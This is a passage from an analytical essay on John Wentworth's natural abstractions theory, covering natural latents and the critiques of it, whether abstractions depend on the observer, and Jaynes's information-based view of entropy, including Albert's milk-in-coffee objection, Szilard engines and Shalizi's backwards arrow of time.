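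The final state depends on X⁰ only through the information F that survives. So if we treat X⁰ as the unknown parameter and X as the data, F is a sufficient statistic. If F is also short, the generalized theorem gives P[X | X⁰] the exponential form, apart from a few exceptions.

Wentworth listed two shortcomings of this argument: the exceptions, and the lack of a proof that what approximately survives resampling is the same as what approximately survives over a distance. A worse problem emerged later with the theorem's requirement that P[X | X⁰] factor along the same causal graph as the original system. In *The Plan* (2022), a yearly progress report, Wentworth announced a "satisfying proof" of the maximum entropy form. By the time Jenner, Lang and Chan published their critique in March 2023, he had told them that the proof of the factorization was wrong and that he thought the whole statement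 had an 80% chance of being false.

The formula therefore remains a conjecture that its author came to doubt. It holds for some systems, including the atoms and gases in equilibrium, but physicists already had the formula for those cases.

### Which variables?

Jenner, Lang and Chan also raised a more basic objection to every version of the theory. Each definition of a natural abstraction begins with a list of variables: the ones to redraw, the ones in each layer, or the ones a summary should make independent. A different list can give different abstractions for the same system.

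Their example is two particles on a line. Both are near +1 or both are near −1, with equal probability, and each has a small normal error of the same size. We can tell roughly where one particle is from the position of the other, so the positions share about 1 bit of information. But we could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and separation. Those two quantities are independent, so this description of the same particles has no redundant information.

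Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. Nobody has reason to use variables that combine the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and an agent's senses don't provide such combinations. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but this doesn't change how much information the patch shares with others, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't.

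One of the critics remained sceptical, objecting that physicists often use the midpoint and separation of two bodies, so a theory that excludes them uses a narrow definition of a reasonable description. The critic also objected that many small changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods can combine into a change that involves the whole system.

I find no step in Wentworth's reply that meets this second point.

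Locality rules out the strangest lists of variables, but it doesn't determine how large the patches should be or where their edges should lie.

On other points Wentworth largely agreed with the critique. The theorems concerned infinite distances, while most useful abstractions matter only at finite ones. A gear's speed, for example, is relevant across a room but not in another galaxy. The theorems also didn't cover how a mind represents an abstraction. He conceded, too, that he had assumed from intuitions about physics that perfectly preserved information would fit into a short summary, which is arguably not true in general.

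There were few experiments. *The Plan* mentions that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, basically failed. A calculation of "local" abstractions in an image-generating neural network worked quite well.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work, much of it with David Lorell, moved away from the maximum entropy form. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

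Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observable world. A latent Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Both conditions can hold approximately. For redundancy, this means that the entropy of Λ given either part alone is at most some small ε. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. One can estimate the temperature very precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. In the atoms example, λ satisfies mediation exactly, and it comes closer to satisfying redundancy as the number of atoms in each half grows.

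The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. To prove the exact case, suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and each determines Λ′, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ, but they are always equal. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ is fixed once Λ is known.

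Suppose Bob's latent satisfies the mediation condition, meaning that it fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it. Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

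Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is in the majority, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If she initially considers all biases equally likely, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

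None of this requires an exponential family or Jaynes's rule. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each determines with certainty.

The approximate theory also has gaps. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that whenever a natural latent with some randomness exists, one determined by the observations exists too. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof, but an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* says that the proof has a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

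Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, calls natural latents a major foothold and says the search for the next one is wide open. *The Plan* does not list the maximum entropy form among the established results. One of the open problems is how to sample a system's low-level details efficiently from its high-level summary, and the 2022 formula would have been useful for this.

### Agreement on the observables

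The theorem requires the agents to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and to assign the same probabilities to what they observe.

A guess about whether the surroundings are hot or cold is right only 60 times in 100 when based on one atom, compared with 94 when based on half the atoms. So λ is close to a natural latent over the halves but far from one over the individual atoms. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

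The agreement on probabilities matters more for the comparison with Jaynes. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent by extending a given distribution over the observables, so the two conditions can't be applied without such a distribution. Suppose two people have never seen a certain coin. One gives every sequence of flips equal probability, and the other spreads probability evenly over the coin's possible biases. Under the first person's distribution, the flips are already independent, so the only natural latent is one that carries no information. Under the second person's, the bias is approximately a natural latent over two long batches of flips.

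Experience can bring people's probabilities together, and Wentworth and Lorell assume it already has. But near agreement isn't always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output always equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

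The relative entropy between their distributions is only about 50 bits, which is small for a system of this size. Yet Alice has an approximate natural latent that contains the entire million-bit message, while Bob has one that is empty. Some readers thought this was the right result, since Alice and Bob hold very different theories of the channel, and 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convince one of the other's theory.

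The post suggests several repairs. One is to construct the latent by resampling. A later addition proves some robustness for this latent, but the error bound grows with the number of variables. Another repair is to assume that the environment follows a single "true distribution" and have both agents look for latents that are natural under it, as far as they can tell. The agents' beliefs would then no longer define the abstractions, but the theory would have to explain what makes a distribution true.

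## The charge that abstractions become observer-relative, step by step

Unless something makes one distribution the true one, each agent has to look for natural latents using its own probabilities. From there, a short argument leads to the charge that natural abstractions depend on the observer:

1. Whether a summary is a natural abstraction depends on a probability distribution P over the system's possible states.
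2. The local structure of physical interaction limits the form of P but does not fix its numbers.
3. The numbers in P represent some observer's information.
4. Observers have different information.
5. Therefore, observers have different natural abstractions.

### Where the argument could stop

Mediation and redundancy are both conditions on probabilities, so it is hard to deny that natural abstractions depend on P. One could try to define them instead by which states are possible, ignoring how probable each one is. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains a definition of this kind, proposed by the information theorists Gács and Körner in 1973. Alice observes one variable and Bob another, and we want to know what both can work out with certainty, each from their own observation alone. We draw a dot for every value either might see, and join one of Alice's dots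 to one of Bob's if the two values can occur together. The dots fall into separate clusters, and Alice and Bob can be certain of agreeing only on which cluster they are in. People who agree about what is possible will agree about the clusters, whatever probabilities they assign.

But certainty is too strict a standard. If Bob sees a perfect copy of Alice's fair bit, the cluster gives the value of the bit. If a fresh coin toss replaces the copy one time in a hundred, every combination becomes possible. This leaves a single cluster, which carries no information, even though the mutual information has only fallen from 1 bit to 0.955. The definition fails in the opposite way for the complete microstates of an isolated gas at two times. Under deterministic laws, each early microstate leads to a single later one, so every cluster contains one history and the "summary" is the entire microstate.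 A useful definition has to ignore rare exceptions and tiny details, which requires probabilities.

The copying chain supports the claim that local structure doesn't determine the probabilities, since the same chain of arrows can transmit all of the first bit or none of it. An opponent would have to get the probabilities from physics. They can measure the copier's error rate, and for a mechanical system they can use Liouville's measure, but neither gives the probability that whoever set the first bit chose 1.

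Jaynes would agree that P represents an observer's information. A frequentist would object that P describes how often things happen, whether or not anyone knows it. De Finetti would object that P expresses opinions, but this strengthens the charge, because even people with the same information could then have different natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell describe their gas example "through a Bayesian lens", beginning with someone who is unsure of the temperature, which fits Jaynes's view better than the frequentist's.

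Observers generally have different information, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two particular agents make the same predictions about two particular parts of the world. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth explained this as meaning that whenever Alice and Bob try to set up a bet on something observable, they find that their odds are roughly the same. One reader pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The answer was that the agents may have different sources and may disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they agree about the two parts. This works if the extra variables have no bearing on those parts. But if an AI system has examined a coin under a microscope and worked out its bias, its odds on the next toss will differ from everyone else's, and the theorem won't apply.

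### Three people and a coin

Suppose a coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is either 0.9 or 0.1, and nobody can tell which by looking. Ann gives the two biases even odds. Ben has heard from a reliable friend that the bias is 0.9, and puts the odds of that at 99 to 1. Clara has tossed the coin all afternoon and knows the bias is 0.9.

For Ann, two tosses match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Seeing one toss reduces her uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.68, so the two tosses share 0.32 bits of information.

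| Person | Probability of heads | After one head | After one tail | Bits shared by two tosses | Bits shared by two batches of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.995 |
| Ben | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.833 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Clara | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

For all three people, the tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. For Ann, redundancy requires more than one toss, because a single toss leaves her with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bias, while ten leave her with 0.003. Over two batches of ten tosses, the bias is therefore close to a natural latent for her. It is also close to one for Ben, although he started with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. For Clara, the bias is a constant, which trivially satisfies both conditions, but an empty summary does too because she has nothing to summarize.

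Ann and Ben have different information but the same natural abstraction. Both would count the heads in a batch, and neither would need to know their order. They might interpret the count differently. After four heads in ten tosses, Ann is almost sure that the bias is 0.1, while Ben still slightly favours 0.9. They also disagree about how many bits of information the count provides. But the disagreement is easy to remove, because each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 9. Two tails would reduce Ben's odds in favour of 0.9 from 99 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

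Clara's extra knowledge removes her need for a summary but does not give her a different one to use instead. So in the coin example, different information leads to different natural abstractions only in the sense that Clara's is empty.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, a theorem Wentworth posted in 2024, helps show how far this kind of agreement extends. If a summary is approximately natural under a weighted average of several distributions, and small changes in the weights don't change its errors, then it is approximately natural under each of those distributions. For redundancy, the summary's error under a distribution with weight α is at most 1/α times its error under the average. If we give Ann's and Ben's distributions equal weight, the redundancy error under either one is at most twice the error under the average.

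The bound is useless when α is tiny, as in the million-bit channel, where Alice and Bob each give the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By Alice's own probabilities, the output leaves only 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits of uncertainty, roughly a billionth of a bit, about her summary, which is the whole message. Dividing by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a million bits again, which is the uncertainty that remains if Bob is right and the output is unrelated to the input. So for Alice and Bob, different information does lead to very different abstractions.

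One reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that realistic agents would blend two incompatible theories into a single distribution before looking for a summary. People usually keep the theories apart. Alice and Bob would each have one summary for a working channel, another for a broken one, and a probability that the channel works. They would share both summaries and differ only in that probability, like Ann and Ben. This describes many scientific disagreements reasonably well, but it requires both people to have thought of the same theories.

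### A mind that knows every microstate

A mind that knew the complete microstate of the world would have a distribution P that gives probability 1 to the actual microstate and 0 to every other. Every variable, including the temperature of a gas, would then be a constant with zero entropy, as the bias is for Clara. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so it would also be zero. The empty summary would satisfy mediation and redundancy with no error, and in the telephone theorem there would be no information to lose between layers. If the laws of nature are deterministic and the mind could calculate their consequences, the same would be true at every later time.

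The example shows that temperature is a natural abstraction only relative to a probability distribution that leaves more than one microstate possible. But whether it is one relative to a given distribution is an ordinary mathematical question. The all-knowing mind could take the probabilities of someone with a thermometer and a pressure gauge and correctly work out which summaries that person should use.

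Temperature might also be useful to the all-knowing mind because it saves computation. Predicting tomorrow's pressure from the microstate requires following every molecule, while predicting it from a few macrovariables takes one line of arithmetic. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth argued that a system could in principle do without natural abstractions by using exponentially more computation or data, but that efficient, correct reasoning goes through them. This is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it. Their results are in bits of information, not computation, and by that measure a summary is of no use to the all-knowing mind, however long its calculations take.

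Such a mind may not be physically possible. In *The Plan*, Wentworth holds that even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about a real gas, and that chaos would amplify that uncertainty.

### One particle in a gas

The five-step argument concerns information. It is easy to confuse with two similar charges, about goals and sensors, because all three conclude that abstractions depend on the observer. Soto put both of those charges to Wentworth in a conversation published in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024).

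Soto began with goals, suggesting that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed. Pressure, temperature and volume summarize nearly everything about a gas's earlier state that helps predict its later state, provided the two times aren't too close together. The particle's later position is part of the later state, so the same three numbers summarize what helps predict it too. In symbols, if

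P(later | earlier) = P(later | summary),

then for any quantity g that one can calculate from the later state,

P(g | earlier) = P(g | summary).

He allowed an exception for someone who wants to know only the tenth most significant bit of the particle's position. No available information improves on a blind guess about that bit, so an empty summary is enough.

Soto didn't accept this. Each value of the pressure corresponds to a set of microstates, and so does each position of the particle, but the two ways of dividing up the microstates are unrelated. Learning the pressure gives essentially no information about where the particle is. Pressure is therefore a good summary for predicting some macrovariables and useless for predicting others.

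Wentworth and Soto are both right, because they answer different questions. Wentworth's equation shows that a summary sufficient for the whole later state is sufficient for any part of it. Soto's example shows that such a summary may contain far more than a particular goal requires. For the particle, the volume matters a little, since the particle must be somewhere in the box, but the pressure can be left out. So a change of goal can shorten the summary but can't add to it.

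Wentworth replied that an agent doesn't get to choose which macrostates to track, because its sensors determine what it can distinguish. It can only choose what further information to discard. Real observations have limited precision, so they already single out pressure, volume and temperature, and without extremely precise data nobody can predict where the particle will be much later.

Let S be everything an agent's sensors allow it to distinguish. Soto concluded that pressure, volume and temperature are natural for people because they contain almost all the useful information in their S. An agent with different sensors would have a different S and might need a different summary. An agent that wanted to track something it couldn't infer from S would fail, though evolution is unlikely to produce creatures with such goals. When Soto asked whether Wentworth disagreed with any of this, Wentworth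 answered, "Yup, that all sounds right."

That is a large concession from someone who had called it pretty clear that there are natural abstractions independent of any observer. It also differs from the one the five-step argument requires. Ann, Ben and Clara see the coin equally well and differ only in what they have learned about it, whereas Soto's two agents may have the same background knowledge but differ in what they can detect.

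### Building better sensors

Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, who hopes to find human concepts inside AI systems. An AI might develop a goal about tiny molecular patterns, and its abstractions might change to suit that goal until people could no longer understand them.

Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. He gave the example of a game in which the players don't learn how to win until late in the game. Until then, the best they can do is gather resources, information and tools that will help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. An agent in that position benefits from learning many natural abstractions and being able to pick up new ones quickly. He thinks people already have this ability. They don't track every natural abstraction, but they could learn basically any of them when needed, including those involved in a goal about molecules.

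Soto restated the reply in terms of sensors. Humans can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras and then think about heat patterns almost as easily as if they saw them directly. Two agents that keep extending their senses should end up able to distinguish similar things, whatever senses they started with. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments. He also suggested defining a natural abstraction as a summary that is good for most observers, using some kind of average over them, although this would be of little use if observers differed widely.

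The reply is convincing for many physical quantities, and science has extended human senses a long way. But the reply changes the claim from "every observer has these abstractions" to "capable observers will eventually acquire them". How soon and how completely they acquire them depends on the observers as well as on the world.

Agents who agree on every probability but see different data can also be left with a small gap in information, according to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026). Suppose Alice and Bob separately toss the same coin the same number of times, and its bias could be any number from 0 to 1. The bias fully explains why their results are alike. If Alice then sees Bob's tosses, her data doubles and the variance of her estimate halves, so she gains ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias. For long runs of tosses, this gain stays about the same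 however much data she already has.

For Ann's coin, which has only two possible biases, the gap almost disappears, because after ten tosses of her own she would learn only about 0.003 bits from ten more. Agents with different views can agree almost perfectly about which of a few possibilities is true, while their estimates of a continuous quantity still differ slightly. A difference this small wouldn't stop them from understanding each other.

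### Does the world limit the choice?

One reader of the conversation thought that Soto had given too little weight to how the world constrains abstractions. People notice that macrostates depend on their senses, the reader argued, and wrongly conclude that there are no such constraints. Anyone can define a "centre" of America as a point with half the population on each side, but almost nothing else depends on where this point is. Pressure affects many other things, so nearly any mind that tries to model the world should arrive at the concept.

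Soto answered that nobody denies that the world shapes people's concepts. A world could still make two very different sets of concepts useful, and showing that ours doesn't takes further argument. He also thought it circular to call a quantity natural because it affects many others, since someone has to decide which others count. If every conceivable grouping of microstates counts, one can construct as many groupings that depend on the centre of America as depend on pressure.

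Locality weakens this last point, because most of those groupings would combine scattered details that no sensor measures together. But this reply relies on what sensors measure, so it brings back the charge that abstractions depend on the observer's sensors.

### Cameras, pixels and honeybees

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions mainly because the minds are alike. They need similar sensors, surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computation. For example, an agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a tarantula won't form the concept of Bulgaria even if it is exposed to history lectures.

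In the essay's best example, only the goal changes. An agent sees a grid of 36 black and white pixels, moves a cursor, and can flip the pixel under it. It scores a point for every pixel that ends up black in the top half or white in the bottom half. A program could list the right action for each pixel, but if training penalizes long programs, the agent will probably use two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". A second agent scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square. It will probably use "rim" and "centre".

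So two otherwise identical agents can have different concepts because their goals differ. But this isn't a counterexample to the theory of natural latents. The grid starts in a random configuration, and if the pixels are independent, no part carries information about any other. The only natural latent is then the empty one, so neither agent's categories were natural abstractions of the grid. One reader added that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict what the other would do.

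Honeybees are a harder case, because people can understand the dance they use to tell other bees where to find flowers. The essay replies that this took years of study by people who particularly wanted to understand bees, so it is not an example of convergence by default.

In the comments, Wentworth agreed that agents need roughly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions. He said they don't need the same sensors, but the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. They don't need the same goals or limits either. One of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis would be to find agents with different goals and limits that had a reason to become generally capable, did so, and still failed to converge. Less capable agents would use different subsets of one discrete set of natural abstractions.

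This makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but unless its defenders had settled on a measure of general capability beforehand, they could always say that an agent that failed to converge wasn't capable enough. The essay also reports a suggestion by Alex Altair, another researcher, that small changes in goals might change an agent's abstractions only slightly, while large changes in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Its author had found no work of this kind.

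The essay also suggests separating the claim that the world has an objective set of good summaries from the claim that different minds converge on them. The first could be true even if many minds never use those summaries, just as general relativity can be the right theory of gravity although most creatures have no concept of it. On this view, differences between minds count against convergence but don't affect the mathematics of natural latents. The five-step argument instead challenges the objectivity of the summaries, even if every mind happens to agree on them.

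### Convergence on human data

*An Ontology of Representations*, a 2026 essay, extends the charge to physics and to the evidence from AI systems. It argues that even for a gas, the microscopic description doesn't determine the macroscopic one by itself. The positions and momenta of classical particles vary continuously, so to count microstates a physicist must first divide their possible values into cells, and the laws of motion don't set the size of the cells.

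The choice of cell size matters little. For a fixed number of molecules, changing it adds the same constant to every entropy, which doesn't affect predictions about heat or work. The choice of macrovariables matters much more, as Jaynes had already shown with his crystal example.

The essay's point about neural networks is better. Researchers often cite similar representations in different networks as evidence that the networks have learned the structure of the world. But image models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, and language models learn from what people wrote. Both kinds of data describe the same human-scale world in terms that suit people, so the models would probably develop similar concepts even if the world allowed many others. A model trained only on quantum simulations or maps of distant galaxies might organize its knowledge quite differently.

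This applies the sensor version of the charge to a whole civilization. It also challenges the reply that agents can build better instruments, because people build instruments to look for what their theories lead them to expect. Physicists relied partly on theory about where to look for the Higgs boson when they chose the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Not every discovery is expected, however. Wilhelm Röntgen had no theory that led him to expect X-rays when he found them in 1895 while studying electrical discharges in glass tubes.

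One reader of the essay thought that shared data couldn't be the whole explanation. The reader described a model that learns which things tend to occur together in sequence. Shuffling the sequences removed 95% of the signal, so the model was using their order. The same kind of signal worked in both text and measurements of gene activity. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, it raised the score from 0.534 to 0.902. People don't decide which genes are active together, so a pattern that appears in both gene activity and text is some evidence of structure beyond human habits of description. It is weaker evidence that minds with very different senses would find the same structure, because people chose which genes to measure and built the instruments.

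## Can an observer's ignorance explain a physical fact?

Milk spreads through a cup of coffee whether or not anyone knows where its molecules are. If the probabilities in statistical mechanics only describe what somebody doesn't know, it is hard to see how they could help explain the mixing. Many physicists and philosophers find this problem more troubling than any puzzle about dice or reference measures. It also extends to abstractions, because it is a fact about the physical world that many minds use the concept of temperature.

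### Milk in coffee

The philosopher David Albert, in *Time and Chance* (2000), asked how anyone could seriously believe that our ignorance of the molecules helps to make milk dissolve in coffee. His argument comes to this:

1. Milk mixes into coffee, and would do so if nobody existed.
2. The usual explanation is that nearly all the microstates compatible with freshly poured milk lead to mixing, and that the actual microstate is very probably one of them.
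3. For Jaynes, "very probably" describes what a person who knows only the macrostate should expect.
4. What a person should expect has no effect on which microstate the cup is in.
5. Therefore, on Jaynes's reading, the probabilities explain why we expect the milk to mix, but not why it does.

In support of the argument, Albert says that probabilities can explain what happens in the world only if they have something to do with it, and in that case merely being ignorant of the microstate can't tell us what they are. He concludes that the equal weighting of microstates is an empirical claim, which we accept because its predictions are correct.

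Probabilities based on ignorance are wrong in some cases. Suppose all we know about an apartment is that it contains a spatula. If we weight the spatula's possible positions by volume, we should expect to find it in the bathtub more often than in a kitchen drawer, because the bathtub is bigger. Jaynes could fairly answer that we know a lot about where people keep spatulas. But someone without that knowledge would reason just as well and still be wrong about spatulas, so ignorance alone can't explain why the same weighting is right about molecules.

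Robertson and Prunkl (2023) point out in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that Albert objects to bringing in ignorance at all, not to differences in what people are ignorant of. Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities therefore doesn't answer his objection. Denbigh and Denbigh (1985), in *Entropy in Relation to Incomplete Knowledge*, feared that treating entropy as human ignorance would tend to undermine the objectivity of science as a whole. That fear seems exaggerated, since nobody on either side doubts that thermodynamics is reliable.

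Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) make Albert's complaint about heat in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*. Heat flows from hot to cold in distant stars, and did so before there were people, so they see no place for observers in the explanation. They also describe a sealed room with a battery-powered heater that may or may not be on. If the heater is on and releases a megajoule at around 300 K, the room's entropy rises by a little over 3,000 J/K, and if it is off, the entropy stays the same. If a person thinks both equally likely, the entropy of their distribution rises by about half that increase, which is wrong in either case.

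The heater example is less of a problem for Jaynes than the coffee example. He equated the two kinds of entropy only for someone who knows the macrovariables, and the person in the heater example hasn't read the thermometer.

### A process that works every time

Jaynes could accept Albert's conclusion about a single cup. Its microstate and the laws of mechanics determine what the milk does, with no need for probabilities. What remains to be explained is why milk mixes every time, although the microstate is different every time. Jaynes gave an explanation of this kind in 1965, in a short proof of the second law for a thermally insulated body:

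- An experimenter sets the body's macrovariables. The microstates compatible with them fill a region of volume W₀ in the space of all positions and momenta, so the initial entropy is k ln W₀.
- The experimenter moves a piston or changes a field. Each starting microstate develops into exactly one later microstate. By Liouville's theorem, the region changes shape but keeps its volume W₀.
- Once the body has settled, the experimenter measures the macrovariables again. All the microstates compatible with the new values, including those that this experiment could never have produced, fill a region of volume W′. The final entropy is k ln W′.
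- If the process is reproducible, every starting microstate leads to the new values. The first region, in its new shape, must then fit inside the second, so W₀ ≤ W′ and the entropy can't have fallen.

For example, when N molecules of a gas expand freely into twice the volume, W′ is 2ᴺ times W₀. A process that reliably gathered the gas back into one half, at its original temperature, would have to fit the larger region into the smaller one. With only 100 molecules, at most one starting microstate in about 10³⁰ could end up in the smaller region.

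The proof relies only on the experimenter's inability to control the microstate, although W₀ also measures their ignorance of it. A vending machine that dispenses milk and coffee has no beliefs, but it also produces the same macrovariables with a different microstate each time. If we replace the experimenter with the machine, every step of the proof still holds.

The proof shows that nobody can reliably unmix milk by such means, but not that milk will mix or how quickly. It also assumes that repeated experiments produce microstates from all over the starting region. Jaynes wrote that the microstate will vary at random over that region. This is a claim about what physically happens, so an observer's ignorance can't make it true.

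In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn reported experiments in which the spins of atomic nuclei turned in step, giving the sample a magnetization. The magnetic field was slightly uneven, so the spins soon fell out of step and the magnetization vanished. A radio pulse then put the faster spins behind the slower ones, so that they caught up and the magnetization came back. Someone who knew only that the magnetization had vanished, and gave equal weight to every microstate compatible with that fact, would wrongly have thought its return practically impossible. Jaynes therefore restricted the second law of thermodynamics to processes that start from complete thermal equilibrium. He added that knowing a body's past can partly make up for not knowing its present microstate.

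In ordinary cases the microstates don't have to vary very precisely, as long as the vending machine doesn't produce the ones that would make milk unmix disproportionately often. Those microstates occupy a minute fraction of the region and lie scattered through it in tiny clusters. As Albert notes, any reasonably smooth weighting therefore gives almost the same predictions as an even one. Two people who disagree about whether to start with even weights over speeds or over energies will still make almost the same predictions about the coffee.

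Albert doesn't get rid of the observer entirely either. In a review of *Time and Chance*, Huggett points out that Albert's rule gives equal weight to all microstates compatible with the information we happen to have. But the facts we happen to know can't melt an ice cube any more than our ignorance can. Using only the current macrostate doesn't always work, because an earlier process may have prepared the body to behave strangely later, as in Hahn's experiment. Huggett suggests that people are entitled to treat microstates as equally likely because they have learned from experience that microstates are distributed that way in nature. Ignorance then has a modest role, in that we base our expectations on past frequencies because we don't know the microstate.

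### What one bit is worth

Jaynes also thought his critics underestimated what information can do. He held that the useful work we can get from a body depends on what we know about its microstate, just as the number of fish a person can catch depends on what that person knows. He called this "not a paradox, but a platitude". In his story of the two kinds of argon, people gained the knowledge and new pistons together. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard published a thought experiment that puts an exact value on the information.

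A box at temperature T contains one molecule. Someone slides a partition into the middle, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets it push the partition towards the empty side. As the space available to the molecule doubles, it does kT ln 2 of work, using heat from the surroundings. Someone who doesn't know which side the molecule is on doesn't know which way to attach the load.

Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, built an electronic version at about 0.1 K. In place of the box were two tiny metal islands, with an extra electron that could tunnel between them. Each cycle had four steps:

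- A control voltage made the electron equally likely to be on either island.
- A detector recorded which island it was on, which is one bit of information.
- The controller quickly changed the voltage to trap the electron there.
- The voltage then returned slowly to its starting value. Heat occasionally lifted the electron to the island where its energy was higher, and the engine recovered this heat as work.

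Over 2,944 cycles, the average yield was 0.75 kT ln 2 per bit, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules. Cycles in which the controller responded correctly yielded about 0.9 kT ln 2. Without the measurement, the controller would have trapped the electron correctly only half the time, and the engine would have consumed an average of 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle. These figures imply that about 3 cycles in 100 went wrong, and that each of those consumed roughly 4 kT ln 2.

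Barker, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics in a Quantum Dot Szilard Engine*, added random errors to the readings of a detector that was already wrong about 2% of the time. The average work stayed within the limit set by the mutual information between the reading and the electron's true state. A reading supplies 0.86 bits with 2% errors, 0.12 bits with 30% errors and none with 50% errors. At 50%, the engine used up work instead of producing it.

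Nobody had to know anything for these engines to run. The bit was a correlation between an electron and a record in a machine, and a confident guess could not have replaced it. By the definitions used here, the engines' yield is not opinion-relative.

The second law still holds if resetting the record takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Most physicists accept this minimum, called Landauer's principle, although Robertson and Prunkl describe a continuing dispute about how general its proofs are.

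Jaynes was therefore right that information has physical consequences. But those consequences occur because a device acts on a record, and milk mixes without any such device. The lack of a record can explain why we fail to unmix the milk or get work from it, but it doesn't cause the mixing.

### The entropy of a careful observer

If entropy is an observer's uncertainty, it also seems to change in the wrong direction. Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, derives this result from three assumptions:

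- The laws of motion are reversible, so two different microstates never lead to the same later one.
- The observer conditions on every measurement.
- Thermodynamic entropy is the entropy of the observer's current distribution.

Suppose an observer doesn't know the values of three bits, and all eight possible sequences are equally probable, so the entropy is 3 bits. At each step, the leftmost bit moves to the right-hand end and the other two shift left, so 011 becomes 110. The observer can read only the leftmost bit. Each move rearranges the probabilities among the sequences without changing the entropy, but each reading removes one bit of uncertainty.

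| Stage | Entropy if the observer remembers every reading | Entropy if the observer uses only the latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any reading | 3 | 3 |
| First reading | 2 | 2 |
| Move, then second reading | 1 | 2 |
| Move, then third reading | 0 | 2 |

The observer who remembers knows the whole sequence at every later time. When measurements are noisy, a single surprising result can increase uncertainty, as two tails would for Ben with his coin, but uncertainty still falls on average. Shalizi comments that on this view "watching a pot closely enough will keep it from boiling".

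For ordinary matter, the fall in entropy would be far too small to notice. A mole of argon at room temperature has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits of missing information, and a thousand 30-bit readings every second for a century would remove at most about 10¹⁴ of them. The more serious problem is that an observer who follows the exact dynamics would find no increase in entropy when two different gases mix, although the thermodynamic entropy rises by 11.5 J/K, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits, for a mole of each.

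Jaynes avoided this result by starting again after each process: he found the maximum entropy distribution for the new values of the macrovariables alone and discarded what the earlier measurements implied about the microstate. The last column of the table shows this procedure for the three bits. Shalizi objects that the laws of motion turn every old measurement into information about the present, and that Jaynes's own rule is to use all the information one has. Entropy falls again when it is maximized subject to both the old and the new measurements. Jaynes also insisted on using a system's history for the spins, so he seems to count history only when he needs it.

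Shalizi reads Jaynes as giving up the second assumption, conditioning. The 1965 paper can also be read more charitably, as giving up the third, because it equates only the canonical distribution's entropy with the thermodynamic entropy. An observer could then remember everything, be less uncertain than the canonical distribution implies, and still calculate the thermodynamic entropy from the current macrovariables. Shalizi considers dropping the third assumption the least troublesome solution. Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, likewise argues that the second law doesn't apply to Shannon's measure of uncertainty.

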